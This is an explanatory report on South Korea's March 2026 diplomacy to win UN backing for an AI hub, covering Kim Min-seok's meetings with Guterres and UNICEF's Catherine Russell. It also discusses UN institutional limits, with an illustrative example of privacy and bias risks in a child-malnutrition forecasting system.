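# Kim Min-seok's March 2026 meetings with Guterres, UNICEF and UNDP on a UN AI hub in South Korea

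## What did South Korea want from the UN in March 2026?

On March 16, 2026, South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, met three UN leaders in New York: Secretary-General António Guterres, Catherine Russell of the children's fund UNICEF, and Alexander De Croo of the UN Development Programme (UNDP). Kim wanted their backing for a "UN AI hub", a centre in South Korea where UN bodies would develop and share uses of artificial intelligence. The next day in Geneva, six UN bodies signed a letter saying they were willing to work towards it. The project was soon renamed the Global AI Hub.

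South Korea wanted the UN to agree that an AI hub should be created and that it should be in Korea. The prime minister's office set out both aims in a statement on March 10. MLex's *South Korea to initiate, host platform to coordinate AI issues* (2026) summarised the statement as saying that the government would lead the creation of a new platform for coordinating AI work across UN agencies and would host its headquarters.

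### What the hub would do

The public description before the trip was short. Lokmat Times' *South Korea* (2026), a March 12 agency report that drew on Korea's Yonhap news agency, described an initiative to bring UN bodies together with South Korea's public and private sectors to produce AI-based solutions to global problems. According to MLex's summary, the prime minister's office said the partners would share AI infrastructure (a loose term for the chips, data centres, data and software that AI systems need) and Korea would run joint projects with the UN agencies.

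Asia Business Daily published a fuller version in late May in *Fierce Competition for the AI Hub Amid Rival Bids* (2026), citing officials in the president's office, the government and the ruling Democratic Party. The officials described a two-stage plan. First, the UN would build a joint AI platform, with specialist staff forming "a single ecosystem". Then each agency would apply AI to its own projects.

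*South Korea's UN AI Push Enters a New Phase* (2026), an analysis by the regional news outlet Breeze in Busan, suggested what each of the bodies that signed in Geneva might bring to the second stage. The International Labour Organization (ILO) could work on retraining workers whose jobs AI changes, the World Health Organization (WHO) on the safe use of AI in health systems, and the World Food Programme on the logistics of getting food to people. These were the outlet's guesses, and Korea had not published a list of such projects.

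The two-stage plan calls for some caution because the *Asia Business Daily* article is a machine translation, published after Korea had won the agencies over, and its sources had helped to persuade them. The article is decent evidence of how Korean officials understood their own proposal, but weaker evidence that Kim presented it to Guterres in those terms in March.

The same officials told Asia Business Daily that rivalry among UN organisations and the suspension of American funding had kept the UN from paying proper attention to AI, and that the agencies had no AI experts and therefore no plans of their own. That last claim is too strong. The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's agency for telecommunications, leads a Geneva-based programme called AI for Good that links dozens of UN agencies and partners, and the World Food Programme already had an AI strategy for its operations,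 as Breeze in Busan pointed out. Still, Korea seems to have been offering a shared team that builds things, whereas AI for Good is a network for meeting and exchanging ideas.

Kim's own account of the hub was vaguer. On March 18, two days after the New York meetings, the prime minister spoke by phone with the Swiss president, Guy Parmelin. Kim's office said he described the hub as an international programme for advancing discussions on technology, rules and education in AI, according to KPL's *PM discusses AI hub cooperation with Swiss president* (2026), a Yonhap report carried by the Lao state news agency. Such a programme would be much less than a headquarters. Kim may have chosen mild words because much of the UN's AI work already happens in Geneva and Switzerland was, by the Korean officials' account, one of the rival bidders. Or the concept itself may have been vague. Breeze in Busan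 argued that Korea could not realistically replace Geneva, and that its real opportunity was in applied work such as training and demonstration projects, which had no established location.

### Where the idea came from

Korean officials trace the bid to Lee Jae-myung, who became president in June 2025. In 2024, while leading the Democratic Party, Lee told the lawmaker Cha Ji-ho to "develop an AI strategy", according to Asia Business Daily. (The article calls the Democrats the ruling party at the time, but they were in opposition under President Yoon Suk Yeol.) Cha had taught at the University of Manchester and worked with the medical charity Doctors Without Borders, and knew senior UN officials from those years. In November 2024 the party set up a Future Governance Committee, whose members included Cha and Kim Woo-chang, a professor at KAIST, a Korean science and technology university. The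 two drafted a plan for an alliance of UN agencies. Cha reportedly worked on AI strategy at night after attending rallies for Yoon's impeachment during the day.

The officials' account flatters the president, and they gave it in hindsight, in May 2026, when there was credit to share. Lee's instruction, as they quoted it, concerned AI strategy in general and did not mention the UN. The alliance of agencies looks more like the work of Cha and Kim Woo-chang.

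On September 29, 2025, Koo Yun-cheol, the deputy prime minister for the economy and finance minister, told a symposium in Seoul that there was "ample potential to attract the United Nations (UN) AI headquarters to Korea". Asia Business Daily's *Deputy Prime Minister Koo Yoonchul* (2025) reports that his reasons were industrial. Koo said the United States had large language models, the systems behind chatbots, but lacked a manufacturing base, while Korea had the factories and was strong in what he called physical AI, meaning robots, self-driving vehicles and other machines that move. He said such machines could kill if misused, so states would need a way to register or manage them. The UN had begun to discuss this, he said, and Korea could take a central part.

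Koo also had economic growth in mind. The minister expected the economy to grow by only about 0.9% that year and called a transformation through AI inevitable if Korea was to recover its momentum. These aims have little in common with Cha's alliance of humanitarian and development agencies apart from the location.

About a month later, on October 31 and November 1, South Korea hosted the leaders' summit of Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), a forum of 21 economies around the Pacific, in Gyeongju. The leaders' joint declaration provided for an Asia-Pacific AI centre in Korea, according to Asia Business Daily. An APEC official told the newspaper that some countries had opposed the centre, and credited the agreement to all-night efforts by Oh Hyun-joo, a deputy director of South Korea's National Security Office.

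APEC is not part of the UN, but the centre apparently widened the government's ambitions. Kim Woo-chang, by then the president's secretary for AI policy, proposed bringing the AI functions of all international organisations to Korea. Koo had talked publicly about a UN headquarters a month before the summit, so the idea was already circulating in the government and did not come entirely from the APEC success, although officials presented it that way.

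The hub proposal fit South Korea's national AI policy. The government's AI plan for 2026 to 2028, the *Republic of Korea AI Action Plan* (*대한민국 인공지능행동계획*) by the National AI Strategy Committee (국가인공지능전략위원회, 2026), aims to make Korea one of the world's top three AI powers. One of its three pillars is a contribution to a global "AI basic society". Cha's office told Asia Business Daily that the idea is to treat AI as a basic social good that secures everyone's well-being, rather than as a technology for profit. In the same article, Cha said that designing global standards with UN agencies would "create opportunities for Korean AI companies". A country can want both, but the commercial aim is a reason for the agencies to look closely at whose products a Korean hub would use.

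On March 10, 2026, Kim Min-seok convened the first meeting of the government-wide task force on the hub. Kim Woo-chang and Cha coordinated the task force. Two days later the prime minister left for the United States, and within a week of the meeting Korea had its letter from six UN bodies. Six organisations rarely agree on a text that fast, so most of the persuading must have happened earlier, through Cha's contacts and the foreign ministry. The officials who spoke to Asia Business Daily said the whole negotiation took a few months, which they considered very quick for the UN.

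### Why the prime minister went

South Korea's president runs the government and nominates a prime minister, who serves as deputy if the National Assembly approves. Kim, a Democratic Party politician who first entered the Assembly in 1996, had been prime minister since July 2025, the first of Lee's presidency. Lokmat Times reported that, in the week of the trip, the government also named Kim head of the "UN AI hub bid committee", which appears to be another name for the task force.

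South Korea probably put its prime minister in charge because the work involved several ministries. The hub needed diplomats to gain access at the UN, the science ministry to represent the technical side and the finance ministry to provide funding. South Korea had recently taken the same approach to the APEC summit. In August 2024 South Korea's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2024) announced that the summit's preparatory committee would move from the ministry to the prime minister "to strengthen government-wide cooperation". Kim inherited that committee and first chaired it in September 2025, according to the ministry's *Prime Minister Kim Min-seok Chairs 8th Meeting of Korea APEC 2025* (2025). By March 2026 he had therefore already led one international project across ministries, and it had produced an AI centre.

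Diplomacy Beyond's *South Korea Signs Letter of Intent with Six UN Agencies* (2026) reports that the prime minister also described the hub as part of Korea's push to become a "global top 3 AI powerhouse", and that Cha, Kim Woo-chang and officials from the ministries concerned accompanied him. Cha and Kim Woo-chang had drafted the alliance of UN agencies while in opposition and were now helping to promote it.

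The drawback of relying on a prime minister to lead a long project is that he may leave office before it is finished. Kim had publicly led the bid for less than four months when he stepped down in June 2026, reportedly to run for the leadership of the Democratic Party (Prokerala, *South Korea*, 2026). He won it in August. The National Assembly approved Han Seong-sook, a former chief executive of the internet company Naver, as the next prime minister on June 30 (Xinhua, *S. Korean National Assembly approves Han Seong-sook as new PM*, 2026).

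### The itinerary, and whom Korea had to persuade

Kim had other business besides the hub on the trip, which lasted about a week. He went first to Washington, where he met Vice President JD Vance and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, on March 12 and discussed tariffs, according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Min-seok* (2026). The next day he had an unscheduled conversation of about 20 minutes with President Donald Trump. Kim said much of it was about North Korea, according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim* (2026).

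After that, the trip focused on the hub. According to Lokmat Times, Kim was scheduled to visit the UN, UNICEF and UNDP in New York, then the WHO, the ILO and the International Organization for Migration (IOM) in Geneva. He planned to visit so many organizations about one hub because of how the UN is structured.

The Secretary-General heads the Secretariat, the UN's central administration, but cannot give orders to specialized agencies such as the WHO, the ILO and the ITU. Each agency is a separate organisation with its own treaty, member states and budget, and its governing bodies choose its head and decide what it works on.

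UNICEF and UNDP are closer to the centre of the UN. They are funds or programmes created by the General Assembly, and each has an executive board of member states that oversees it. The Secretary-General has a say in who leads them, but their money comes from voluntary contributions, mostly from governments, and their boards monitor how they spend it. The IOM belongs to a third category, which the UN calls "related organizations", and has its own treaty and members.

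South Korea hoped to gather AI work from across the UN system, but it had to ask each UN body separately, and one body's agreement did not commit the others.

South Korea could realistically get a letter of intent from a week of such visits. In such a letter, the signatories say they are willing to work towards an agreement, but it binds nobody. Diplomacy Beyond reported that the Geneva letter left the hub's governance, structure and funding to later talks. Breeze in Busan gave a longer list of what a letter of this kind leaves open, including legal status, immunities, staffing and how far an institution could run its own administration without the host government.

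Settling those points requires a host-country agreement, which is binding and sets an international body's legal status, immunities and working terms in the country that hosts it. Korea had already negotiated one with the Green Climate Fund, which finances climate projects in developing countries and has its headquarters in Songdo, west of Seoul. That agreement covers how Korea treats the fund's officials, the conditions under which the fund can work independently, and what Korea owes it as host. Breeze in Busan treated the fund as the best evidence that Korea could be a serious host.

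Immunities would matter a good deal for an AI hub because UN bodies hold health records and data on refugees and migrants. Cha's office told Asia Business Daily that the agencies saw Korea as a place where they could share data safely without depending on the United States or China. A headquarters agreement normally puts an organisation's files beyond the reach of local courts and police, but a letter of intent gives the agencies no such protection. Breeze in Busan reported that, as of late March, Korea had not announced a headquarters agreement for the hub or chosen a city for it.

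## What did Guterres support, and what could he promise?

Guterres could encourage Kim and help bring UN bodies together around the hub. He could not promise that they would join it or that Korea would host it, because others would make those decisions. It is less clear what he supported on March 16. Korean officials later claimed that he called the plan innovative, but that would not amount to backing Korea as the host.

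### The meeting

Few details of the conversation are public. New Kerala's *S. Korea PM Kim Visits US for UN AI Hub Bid*, a news agency report from March 12, listed the New York stops as the UN, UNICEF and UNDP, in that order. This was the plan before Kim left Seoul, and the visits may have gone differently. It is unclear how long Guterres and Kim talked, whether they discussed anything besides the hub, or who else attended.

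Prime Minister Kim was travelling to promote Korea's bid for the hub and planned to discuss it with Guterres, New Kerala reported. Guterres could welcome the idea of UN bodies pooling their AI work without saying whether they should do it in Korea.

The visit was not the UN's main news that day. The UN's *Noon briefing of 16 March 2026* (2026) opened with Guterres's trip to Belgium the next day, where he was due to hold informal talks with the leaders of EU member states and meet the heads of the main EU institutions. An automatic transcript of the briefing is titled *Belgium, Islamophobia, Lebanon & other topics* (UN Transcripts, 2026). The briefing's priorities are weak evidence of how Guterres regarded the hub, since a spokesman's briefing mostly follows the day's crises.

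Guterres's reported reaction to the hub comes from the Korean side. A UN readout, or short official summary of the meeting, would be the best evidence of what he was willing to support in public. The UN publishes readouts of some of the Secretary-General's meetings. Its *Latest Statements* page lists two from September 24, 2025, for meetings with the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, and the president of Gabon, Brice Clotaire Oligui Nguema.

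Korean accounts can still be informative when read closely. Kim met the heads of the ILO, the IOM and the WHO in Geneva and outlined what Diplomacy Beyond called "Seoul's hosting plan and vision". According to the prime minister's office, the three expressed support for the South Korean initiative and agreed to keep in close contact about the details. The office had every reason to report any commitment to Korea as host, but it described only support for an initiative. Any similar phrase about Guterres should be read just as narrowly, as support for the initiative rather than a commitment to Korea as host.

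### Did he call the plan innovative?

The claim comes from the late-May Asia Business Daily article on how Korea won the hub. People familiar with the negotiations told the newspaper that senior White House officials, the Secretary-General and the Swiss president "all responded that it was innovative".

This claim calls for caution because the newspaper did not name the people who made it or say when or where Guterres used the word. He may have said it to Kim on March 16, or to someone else in another conversation. The article is a machine translation, so "innovative" may not be the word he used. It is also a little suspicious that three very different parties gave the same one-word verdict.

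The same article lists South Korea, the United States, China, Japan, Switzerland, the United Arab Emirates and India as competitors for the hub. If the list is right, two of the three parties that reportedly called the Korean plan innovative, the American and Swiss officials, represented rival bidders. We can therefore infer very little from the word "innovative" about where anyone, including Guterres, wanted the hub to go.

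It is still plausible that he liked the idea. In 2025 he had launched UN80, a reform programme meant to make the UN cheaper and less fragmented, and a shared AI team would spare each agency the cost of building its own. He had also been arguing for months that poorer countries needed more help with AI. All this is consistent with a polite and probably sincere compliment. But two months later Korean officials were using the compliment to explain why they had beaten richer offers, and it is not enough evidence for that.

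### What Korea had already done at the UN

If Guterres told Kim that he supported Korea's multilateral work on AI, he had plenty of examples to cite. The most prominent was a high-level Security Council debate on AI and international peace and security in September 2025, six months earlier. Korea was an elected member of the council in 2024 and 2025, and it held the monthly rotating presidency that September, when world leaders gather in New York for the General Assembly. The presidency allowed Korea to choose the debate's theme.

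Lee Jae-myung chaired the September 24 meeting, becoming the first Korean president to lead an open debate of the Security Council, according to The Asia Business Daily's *First Korean President to Preside Over Security Council Open Debate*. Lee called AI a "civilizational paradigm shift" and warned that failure to adapt would deepen global inequality. Lee said AI could become "a ferocious beast" or something more like a friendly character from the animated film *KPop Demon Hunters*. Lee also said Korea would lead international cooperation and use its turn as APEC chair to push for an agreement on AI.

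Before Kim arrived in March, Guterres had already taken part in a Security Council debate on AI with President Lee. UN Photo's *Security Council Meets on Artificial intelligence and International Peace and Security* shows the two sitting side by side. Lee began his speech by thanking Guterres and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Choi Yejin, for their "profound insights", according to the text published in The Asia Business Daily's *President Lee Jaemyung's Opening Remarks at the UN Security Council Open Debate*.

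Lee and Guterres also met privately that week. South Korea's presidential office (2025) reported that Guterres called Korea a trusted partner, praised its balanced voice at a time of international division, and said its North Korea policy was wise and the UN would support it. The office's Korean summary did not mention AI. At least by Korea's account, Guterres thought well of the country, but for reasons that had little to do with a hub. Korea had also done the sort of routine work that a Secretary-General values. In a review of the month's Security Council presidency, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs took credit for leading the adoption of three resolutions, on sanctions in Sudan, missing persons in Iraq and Kuwait, and a force to suppress gangs.

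Korea had been active on narrower AI questions as well. Together with the Netherlands it sponsors a yearly resolution on AI in the military, the only UN resolution on the subject. The UN adopted it for the third year running in late 2026, as the Korean Culture and Information Service (2026) reported in *UN to use Seoul-led resolution on AI in military for third year*. By the time of Kim's visit, it had therefore passed twice. And on February 12, 2026, about a month before the visit, Korea's UN ambassador, Cha Ji-hoon, welcomed diplomats in New York to a discussion of AI and the prevention of violent extremism. The text of the speech is in *Amb. Cha at the Special Dialogue on AI and PCVE* (Cha, 2026). (The ambassador is a different person from Cha Ji-ho, the lawmaker who helped to design the hub.)

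In each of these cases, Korea started a discussion or drafted a text. They show that Korea takes part in UN diplomacy on AI and is fairly good at it. But hosting an institution also takes money, buildings, legal immunities and a willingness to let the staff work independently, and chairing a debate is little evidence of those. Guterres could sincerely support Korea's diplomacy without having an opinion on whether the hub should be there.

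### The limits of the job

The UN's founding treaty, the UN Charter, calls the Secretary-General the organisation's "chief administrative officer". Guterres runs the Secretariat, so he could have told its staff to work with Korea, for instance by asking its technology office to advise on the hub's design.

Guterres can also bring together the heads of UN organisations, including the WHO, the ILO and the ITU, through the UN System Chief Executives Board, which he chairs. The board coordinates the organisations' work, and in 2022 it endorsed a set of principles for the ethical use of AI across the UN system. Each organisation then had to put the principles into practice itself. Guterres could likewise have put the hub on the board's agenda and urged the other members to consider it, but they would have been free to decline.

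Guterres's approval probably has some value. An agency head considering signing a letter with Korea would like to know that the Secretary-General does not object, and the finance ministry in Seoul may find it easier to fund a project he has praised. That would explain why Kim went to New York first, even though the six signatures came in Geneva.

Money would have been harder for Guterres to promise. The General Assembly, in which all 193 member states have a vote, approves the UN's regular budget after committees of diplomats and experts review the Secretary-General's proposals. Guterres could not have set aside part of that budget for a centre in Korea on his own authority. He can accept voluntary contributions, so Korea could offer to pay for a project within the Secretariat. But if a gift would leave the UN with further costs, such as paying staff after the donor's money runs out, the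 UN's financial rules require the Assembly's consent.

Guterres also could not sign on behalf of the specialized agencies. The WHO, for example, would have to agree under its own rules to move staff to Korea or put health data on a shared platform. Guterres has more influence over UNICEF and UNDP, but Kim still had to win over Russell and De Croo separately, and each gave their own response to the hub.

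Guterres could have committed the Secretariat, within the limits of its mandates and money, but it does not seem to have joined. On May 21 nine international organisations issued a joint statement with Korea on the hub. Digital Today's *South Korea declares Global AI Hub vision with nine international organisations* lists them, including the ILO, the IOM, the ITU and UNDP, but not the Secretariat. The Secretariat may be absent because the hub was meant for bodies that run programmes in health, work, food and migration. Still, if Guterres had given Kim a firm promise in March, the May statement would have been an obvious place to include it.

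He also had a political reason to avoid choosing a host. The Charter forbids the Secretary-General to take instructions from any government, and member states expect him to treat them evenly. If the Korean list of bidders is accurate, endorsing Korea would have meant siding against the United States and China, which both have a veto in the Security Council, as well as Japan, India, Switzerland and the United Arab Emirates.

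On February 19, 2026, less than a month before he met Kim, Guterres spoke at India's AI summit in New Delhi and congratulated the country on hosting it, according to Digital Watch's *Keynote-António Guterres* (2026). On July 16 he arrived in Shanghai for China's World AI Conference and told Chinese state media that he hoped AI would serve everyone, including the Global South, as China Radio International (2026) reported in *구테흐스 유엔 사무총장, 인공지능은 모든 사람들을 위해 봉사해야* ("AI must serve all people"). China was using the conference to promote its own new body, the World AI Cooperation Organization, which President Xi Jinping described as a milestone in the history of AI. Both countries were reportedly competing with Korea, and Guterres was friendly at both events, so he probably treated Kim in a similar way.

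### The UN's own AI bodies

Guterres already had an AI programme when Kim met him, and it did not depend on a hub. He had set it out in September 2025, the day after Lee's Security Council debate, in a speech launching one part of it, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. He said a global system for AI would rest on "policy, science and capacity". The General Assembly had created institutions for the first two that August and limited both to non-military AI.

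The science body is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which has 40 experts from different regions and disciplines. Guterres proposed the members and the General Assembly appointed them. They serve as individuals, not as government representatives. Their main task is a yearly report that summarizes research on AI's capabilities, risks and effects. The report is supposed to inform policy without telling governments which policy to choose. The closest comparison is the UN's climate panel, which reviews climate research for governments in a similar way but on a far larger scale.

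Guterres promoted the panel heavily in the weeks before he met Kim. At an event alongside the Indian summit, he said science could turn AI "from a source of uncertainty into a reliable engine" for the UN's development goals, according to Global Issues' *Science-led governance of AI can help power sustainable development* (2026). He wanted policy to be "as smart as the technology it seeks to guide".

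The policy body is the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a yearly meeting at which governments, companies, researchers and campaigners discuss how to govern AI. The General Assembly scheduled the first for Geneva in July 2026 and the second for New York in 2027. UN Transcripts' *AI opportunities and implications* outlines the sessions. A member state and a representative of another group co-chair each thematic discussion, and up to two discussions run at once. Members of the scientific panel may introduce the topic, a moderated panel follows, and then countries speak. One theme covers the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical effects of AI. This format does not produce binding rules or software.

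The panel assesses evidence and the Dialogue gives governments a place to argue about policy, while Korea's hub, as Korean officials described it, would employ specialists to build AI tools for UN agencies. This is closest to the third item on Guterres's list, capacity, meaning the skills, computers and data that countries and institutions need to use AI. If he saw the hub that way, he had good reason to welcome it, since it would fill a gap without competing with the two bodies he had spent a year promoting.

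Kim sometimes made the hub sound more like a rival to the Global Dialogue, which is meant for discussing rules. In the phone call with the Swiss president two days later, he included discussions of rules in the hub's work, according to his office's account. A hub that did this would overlap with the Global Dialogue, and Guterres would have had less reason to be enthusiastic.

In October 2026 the UN named Cha Ji-hoon, South Korea's UN ambassador, as co-chair of the 2027 Dialogue, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's UN envoy named co-chair of global AI governance dialogue* (2026). The other co-chair is Mutryce Agatha Williams, the ambassador of Saint Kitts and Nevis, and the meeting is due to take place in New York on May 3 and 4, according to EconoTimes' *South Korean Envoy Named Co-Chair of 2027 U.N. AI Governance Dialogue* (2026). The co-chairs help plan the meeting and consult governments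 about what it should cover.

The co-chair role is a diplomatic success for Korea and gives it some say over the UN's main discussion of AI policy, but it has no formal connection with the hub. The president of the General Assembly appoints the co-chairs, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, so the choice was not a favour from Guterres or a belated answer to Kim. The role may also make Korea's position slightly awkward, because a co-chair has to be fair to every country, including those that wanted the hub, and Korea will be trying to launch the hub in the same year.

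### A Secretary-General on the way out

Guterres's second five-year term ends on December 31, 2026. When he met Kim, he had nine and a half months left, and the race to replace him had begun. Michelle Bachelet, Rafael Grossi, Rebeca Grynspan and Macky Sall were due to take questions from member states on April 21 and 22, according to 1 for 8 Billion's *SG Candidates to Face Questions before General Assembly on 21-22 April*. Korean officials told Asia Business Daily in May that they hoped to launch the hub in 2027. By then Guterres would be out of office, and his successor would not be bound by any personal assurance he had given.

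Lee and Guterres met again on September 22, 2026, late in Guterres's term, and discussed the Korean Peninsula and cooperation between Korea and the UN (The Korea Herald, *Lee, UN chief Guterres discuss Korean Peninsula issues, S. Korea-UN cooperation*, 2026).

By November, Guterres's public message on AI had shifted towards its dangers. Xinhua's *유엔 사무총장 "AI 위험 관리 다자 프레임워크 구축해야"* (2026) reports that on November 23, at a special summit on AI safety held by the UN and the government of Barbados, he called for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, backed by trustworthy independent oversight. He said that AI systems were becoming more powerful and that countries differed greatly in their ability to cope with the risks. He thought countries did not all need the same approach, but they needed comparable ways of testing AI and a common vocabulary, and they needed to learn from each other's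 serious accidents. He also wanted countries to be able to check whether an AI system works safely in local conditions.

If UN agencies built and tested AI tools together at a Korean hub, they might develop shared tests and learn more about how a medical system trained in one country performs in another. But Guterres was asking for oversight of AI developers and their products, and for agreement between governments on how to manage risk. Korea had offered a place to build AI tools, and the oversight he wanted would need powers that neither he nor the hub had.

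## Why did UNICEF press for safety and ethics?

UNICEF wanted to use the hub, but it worried that AI systems could expose children's private data, miss the children who most need help, or be used against their families. Its executive director, Catherine Russell, explained this publicly in late April 2026, six weeks after she met Kim in New York.

Few details of Kim's March 16 meeting with Russell in New York are public, as with his meeting with Guterres. It is unclear how much Russell said about safety and ethics, or how Kim replied. Her later statements are a reasonable guide to her views, because UNICEF had held much the same position on AI for years, but they do not show what she said that day.

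The best source for those views is an interview published in The Korea Times on April 28, the day Russell arrived in Seoul for talks. *UNICEF executive director visits Seoul to discuss AI hub partnership* (Park, 2026) contains answers that Russell gave in writing before the trip. Written answers usually go through a press office, so these probably give UNICEF's considered position.

Russell thought AI could transform how UNICEF works for children. She mentioned warning systems that predict humanitarian crises before they fully develop, and digital platforms that bring health care and schooling to children in remote places. But she said AI posed real risks to children through "privacy violations, biased systems or misuse". She wanted protections for children's rights "built in from the start, not added as an afterthought".

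### UNICEF's guidance on AI

Russell's list of risks closely follows guidance that UNICEF first published in 2020 for governments and companies. The third version came out in December 2025, three months before Kim's visit. The guidance is based on the Convention on the Rights of the Child, a 1989 treaty that every UN member state except the United States has ratified. The treaty gives children a right to privacy and protection from discrimination, and requires governments to treat a child's best interests as a primary consideration.

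UNICEF's guidance applies those rights to AI. UNICEF asks governments and companies to keep children safe, protect their data, and check that systems do not treat some groups of children worse than others. They should also be able to explain how a system reaches its results, and someone should be answerable when it does harm. UNICEF wants children to have a say in the design of systems that affect them, and governments to supervise the companies involved. The guidance is not binding, though a government that ignores it may break the treaty or its own privacy law.

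Most of these demands would make sense for adults too, but the case for treating children separately is that they are less able to protect themselves. *Children's Rights at the AI Global Dialogue*, a joint statement published in Korean, argues that children are still developing and may lack the experience, knowledge or power to understand a harmful automated system, challenge it or seek a remedy. Children also live with the consequences for longer. An aid worker's record of a two-year-old could still be in a database when that person applies for a job or a visa.

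### How a crisis warning system could go wrong

Suppose UNICEF wanted to predict where young children would become dangerously malnourished over the next three months. This example is invented, but Russell described this kind of system. Developers would gather food prices, rainfall figures, lists of families receiving aid and clinic records of children's weight. They would train a model on data from past years to find patterns that came before a rise in malnutrition. Every month the model would give each district a risk score, and UNICEF would send treatment to the districts with the highest scores before their clinics filled up.

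The privacy problem begins with the clinic records. Even without names, a child's age, sex, number of siblings and the date of a clinic visit may be enough to identify the family in a small village. Parents could in theory refuse to share the data, but a mother who has brought a hungry child to a clinic would find it hard to refuse.

A model can be biased even if every record it uses is accurate. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 malnourished young children. In the first, most families live near a clinic, so staff see 800 of those children. In the second, clinics are far away and staff see only 200. A model that relies on clinic records would estimate that need is four times as high in the first district, although it is equal in both. If UNICEF used the model to divide 1,000 courses of treatment, it would send 800 to the first district and 200 to the second. The next year's records would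 then show the same split in children treated, and the model would appear to have been right.

More computing power would not fix this, because some children are missing from the data. UNICEF would need to send people to both districts to measure a random sample of children. If they measured 500 in each district, they would find about 50 malnourished children in each, and the developers could correct the model. Someone has to plan and budget for that survey before the system starts directing aid.

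Misuse is harder to prevent by technical means. If a forecast shows that food will run out in a district and families will leave, an aid agency could use it to prepare shelter, but a neighbouring government could use it to close the border. Lists of families are even more dangerous. In 2021 Human Rights Watch reported that the UN refugee agency, UNHCR, had collected data to help Rohingya refugees and shared it with Bangladesh, which passed it to the government of Myanmar, the country they had fled. UNHCR denied wrongdoing and said it had asked the refugees for permission, but it did not dispute that Myanmar had received the data.

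### What "from the start" would change

The most useful safeguard in this example is to decide at the start that the system will predict conditions for districts, not families. Clinics could then send monthly totals and keep the individual records. UNHCR showed that forecasts can work with fairly coarse data through Project Jetson, an experiment that began in Somalia in 2017. It tried to predict how many people would arrive in each region, and one of its signals was the price of goats. The price fell when families who were about to leave sold their goats, which could not survive the journey.

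That choice is much harder to make later. Once clinics have sent individual records to a central database, several organisations may hold copies, and developers may have trained models on them. Deleting the original file does not remove the copies and may not remove everything a model has retained from the data.

The developers would also have to agree at the start on who could see the forecasts and for what purpose. They would test the system separately for remote districts and minority groups before anyone used it to direct aid. They would name a person with the authority to overrule it or switch it off, and give local health workers a way to report wrong scores.

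These protections have drawbacks, and some of them conflict. District totals can hide a small group that is starving in an otherwise comfortable district. To check whether a system neglects an ethnic minority, the developers need to know who belongs to it, which is some of the most dangerous information they could hold. If protections delay a warning, children can die. Russell's demand for safeguards therefore does not settle how much data a system should use, but it does mean that people responsible for children's welfare should decide this before the engineers do.

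The hub makes the question more pressing because one of its planned roles, according to Digital Today, is to share data, models and demonstration cases between organisations and countries. For example, UNICEF might collect a child's details for a vaccination campaign, and another body might then use them to study migration. The study could be worthwhile, but the parents would not have agreed to it when they consented to the vaccination.

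### Russell's conditions

Russell told Park that, besides the safeguards, the hub needed strong governance and "sustainable financing" to become a credible multilateral platform. She did not explain either condition, but both matter for a system like the one described above.

Governance determines who can approve a project, see the data or stop a system that is doing harm. If Korea pays for the hub, houses it and supplies much of its staff, the UN bodies will want a guarantee that they can still say no. Korean officials told Asia Business Daily that by late May they were discussing with the UN how many people it would send and what share of the staff would be Korean.

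Lasting finance is also partly a safety matter. Health ministries that come to rely on a warning system may stop collecting information in other ways, so they would be worse off than before if the money ran out and nobody maintained the system. In May the Korean government was considering whether to include the hub's costs in its 2027 budget. One year's funding would help the hub open, but it falls short of the commitment Russell seems to have had in mind.

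Russell also wanted UNICEF to have a "formal staff presence" in the hub, and said it was working towards a host-country agreement for that purpose. UNICEF already has an office in Seoul, but it opened in 2017 as an extension of the division that raises money from governments, according to UNICEF's *What We Do*. Staff inside the hub could follow how developers build a system and raise objections while it is still easy to change.

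As part of the UN, UNICEF already has basic legal immunities under a 1946 convention that Korea has joined. The convention leaves open who is legally responsible for children's data on computers that UNICEF shares with Korean institutions and other agencies. A host-country agreement could address this.

Russell called UNICEF "very committed" to the hub and did not say that it would leave if Korea failed to meet her conditions. It is also unclear whether Korea resisted them. *UNICEF Executive Director Visits Korea to Reaffirm Partnership for the World's Children* (2026), an article by Ji for UNICEF, reports that Russell met Kim on April 28 and that both sides agreed on a phased approach with strong legal and governance foundations. This time the account comes from the UN side, so it is decent evidence that Kim accepted the general point about governance, though it does not show that he accepted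 any particular rule.

### When UNICEF signed

UNICEF was not one of the six bodies that signed the letter of intent in Geneva on March 17, the day after Kim met Russell. No source says that doubt was the reason, and an organisation can also miss a signing because its legal review is unfinished. UNHCR and the UN Environment Programme did not sign that day either, and all three later joined the May 21 declaration.

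It is unclear when UNICEF signed its own letter. In the interview published on April 28, Russell called the letter "a significant step" and said the two sides were still moving towards signing. On May 18, Ji reported that UNICEF had signed. Russell wrote her answers before the trip, so the signing could have happened at any time from shortly before the visit to mid-May. The visit, which UNICEF dates to April 28 and 29, would have been a natural occasion, but neither report says Russell signed the letter in Seoul.

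She did take part in a different signing there on April 28, when UNICEF and South Korea's National Assembly signed a joint commitment to put children at the centre of Korea's foreign aid. According to Park, the commitment covers development, humanitarian work and climate projects. It is separate from the letter on the hub, so its date can't be taken as the letter's.

### Korea as a donor

UNICEF had good reason to stay on friendly terms with Korea. Public and private donors there gave it $228.5 million in 2025, making Korea its sixth-largest source of money, Park reported. Recent government funding includes $70 million for health, water and sanitation in 35 countries, and $42 million for climate work such as solar-powered water systems. Korea also committed $55 million for the first year of a programme, begun in 2024, for children in humanitarian crises.

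Sources disagree about the longer-term total. Park reported that the Korean government alone had given more than $800 million since 2010, the year Korea joined the OECD's committee of aid donors. Ji reported that Korea had committed more than $800 million since 2020. These are probably the same total with different starting dates, since Park and Ji both give nearly the same number of people helped, about 110 million.

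The starting date of 2010 fits the other evidence better. *Building Stronger UNICEF-Korea Alliance in Seoul* (Ji, 2025) reports that Korean contributions reached a record $142 million in 2024, more than double the year before, so the 2023 figure was below $71 million. Even if all the money from 2025 had come from the government, Korea would have had to give about $120 million a year from 2020 to 2022 to reach $800 million by the end of 2025. That is possible, but contributions would have had to be close to the 2024 record for three years and then fall sharply in 2023.

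"More than $800 million since 2010" is the safer statement, because it is true whether or not the later date is also right. The later date could be right if "committed" includes money that Korea has promised for future years, or if UNICEF counted private donations.

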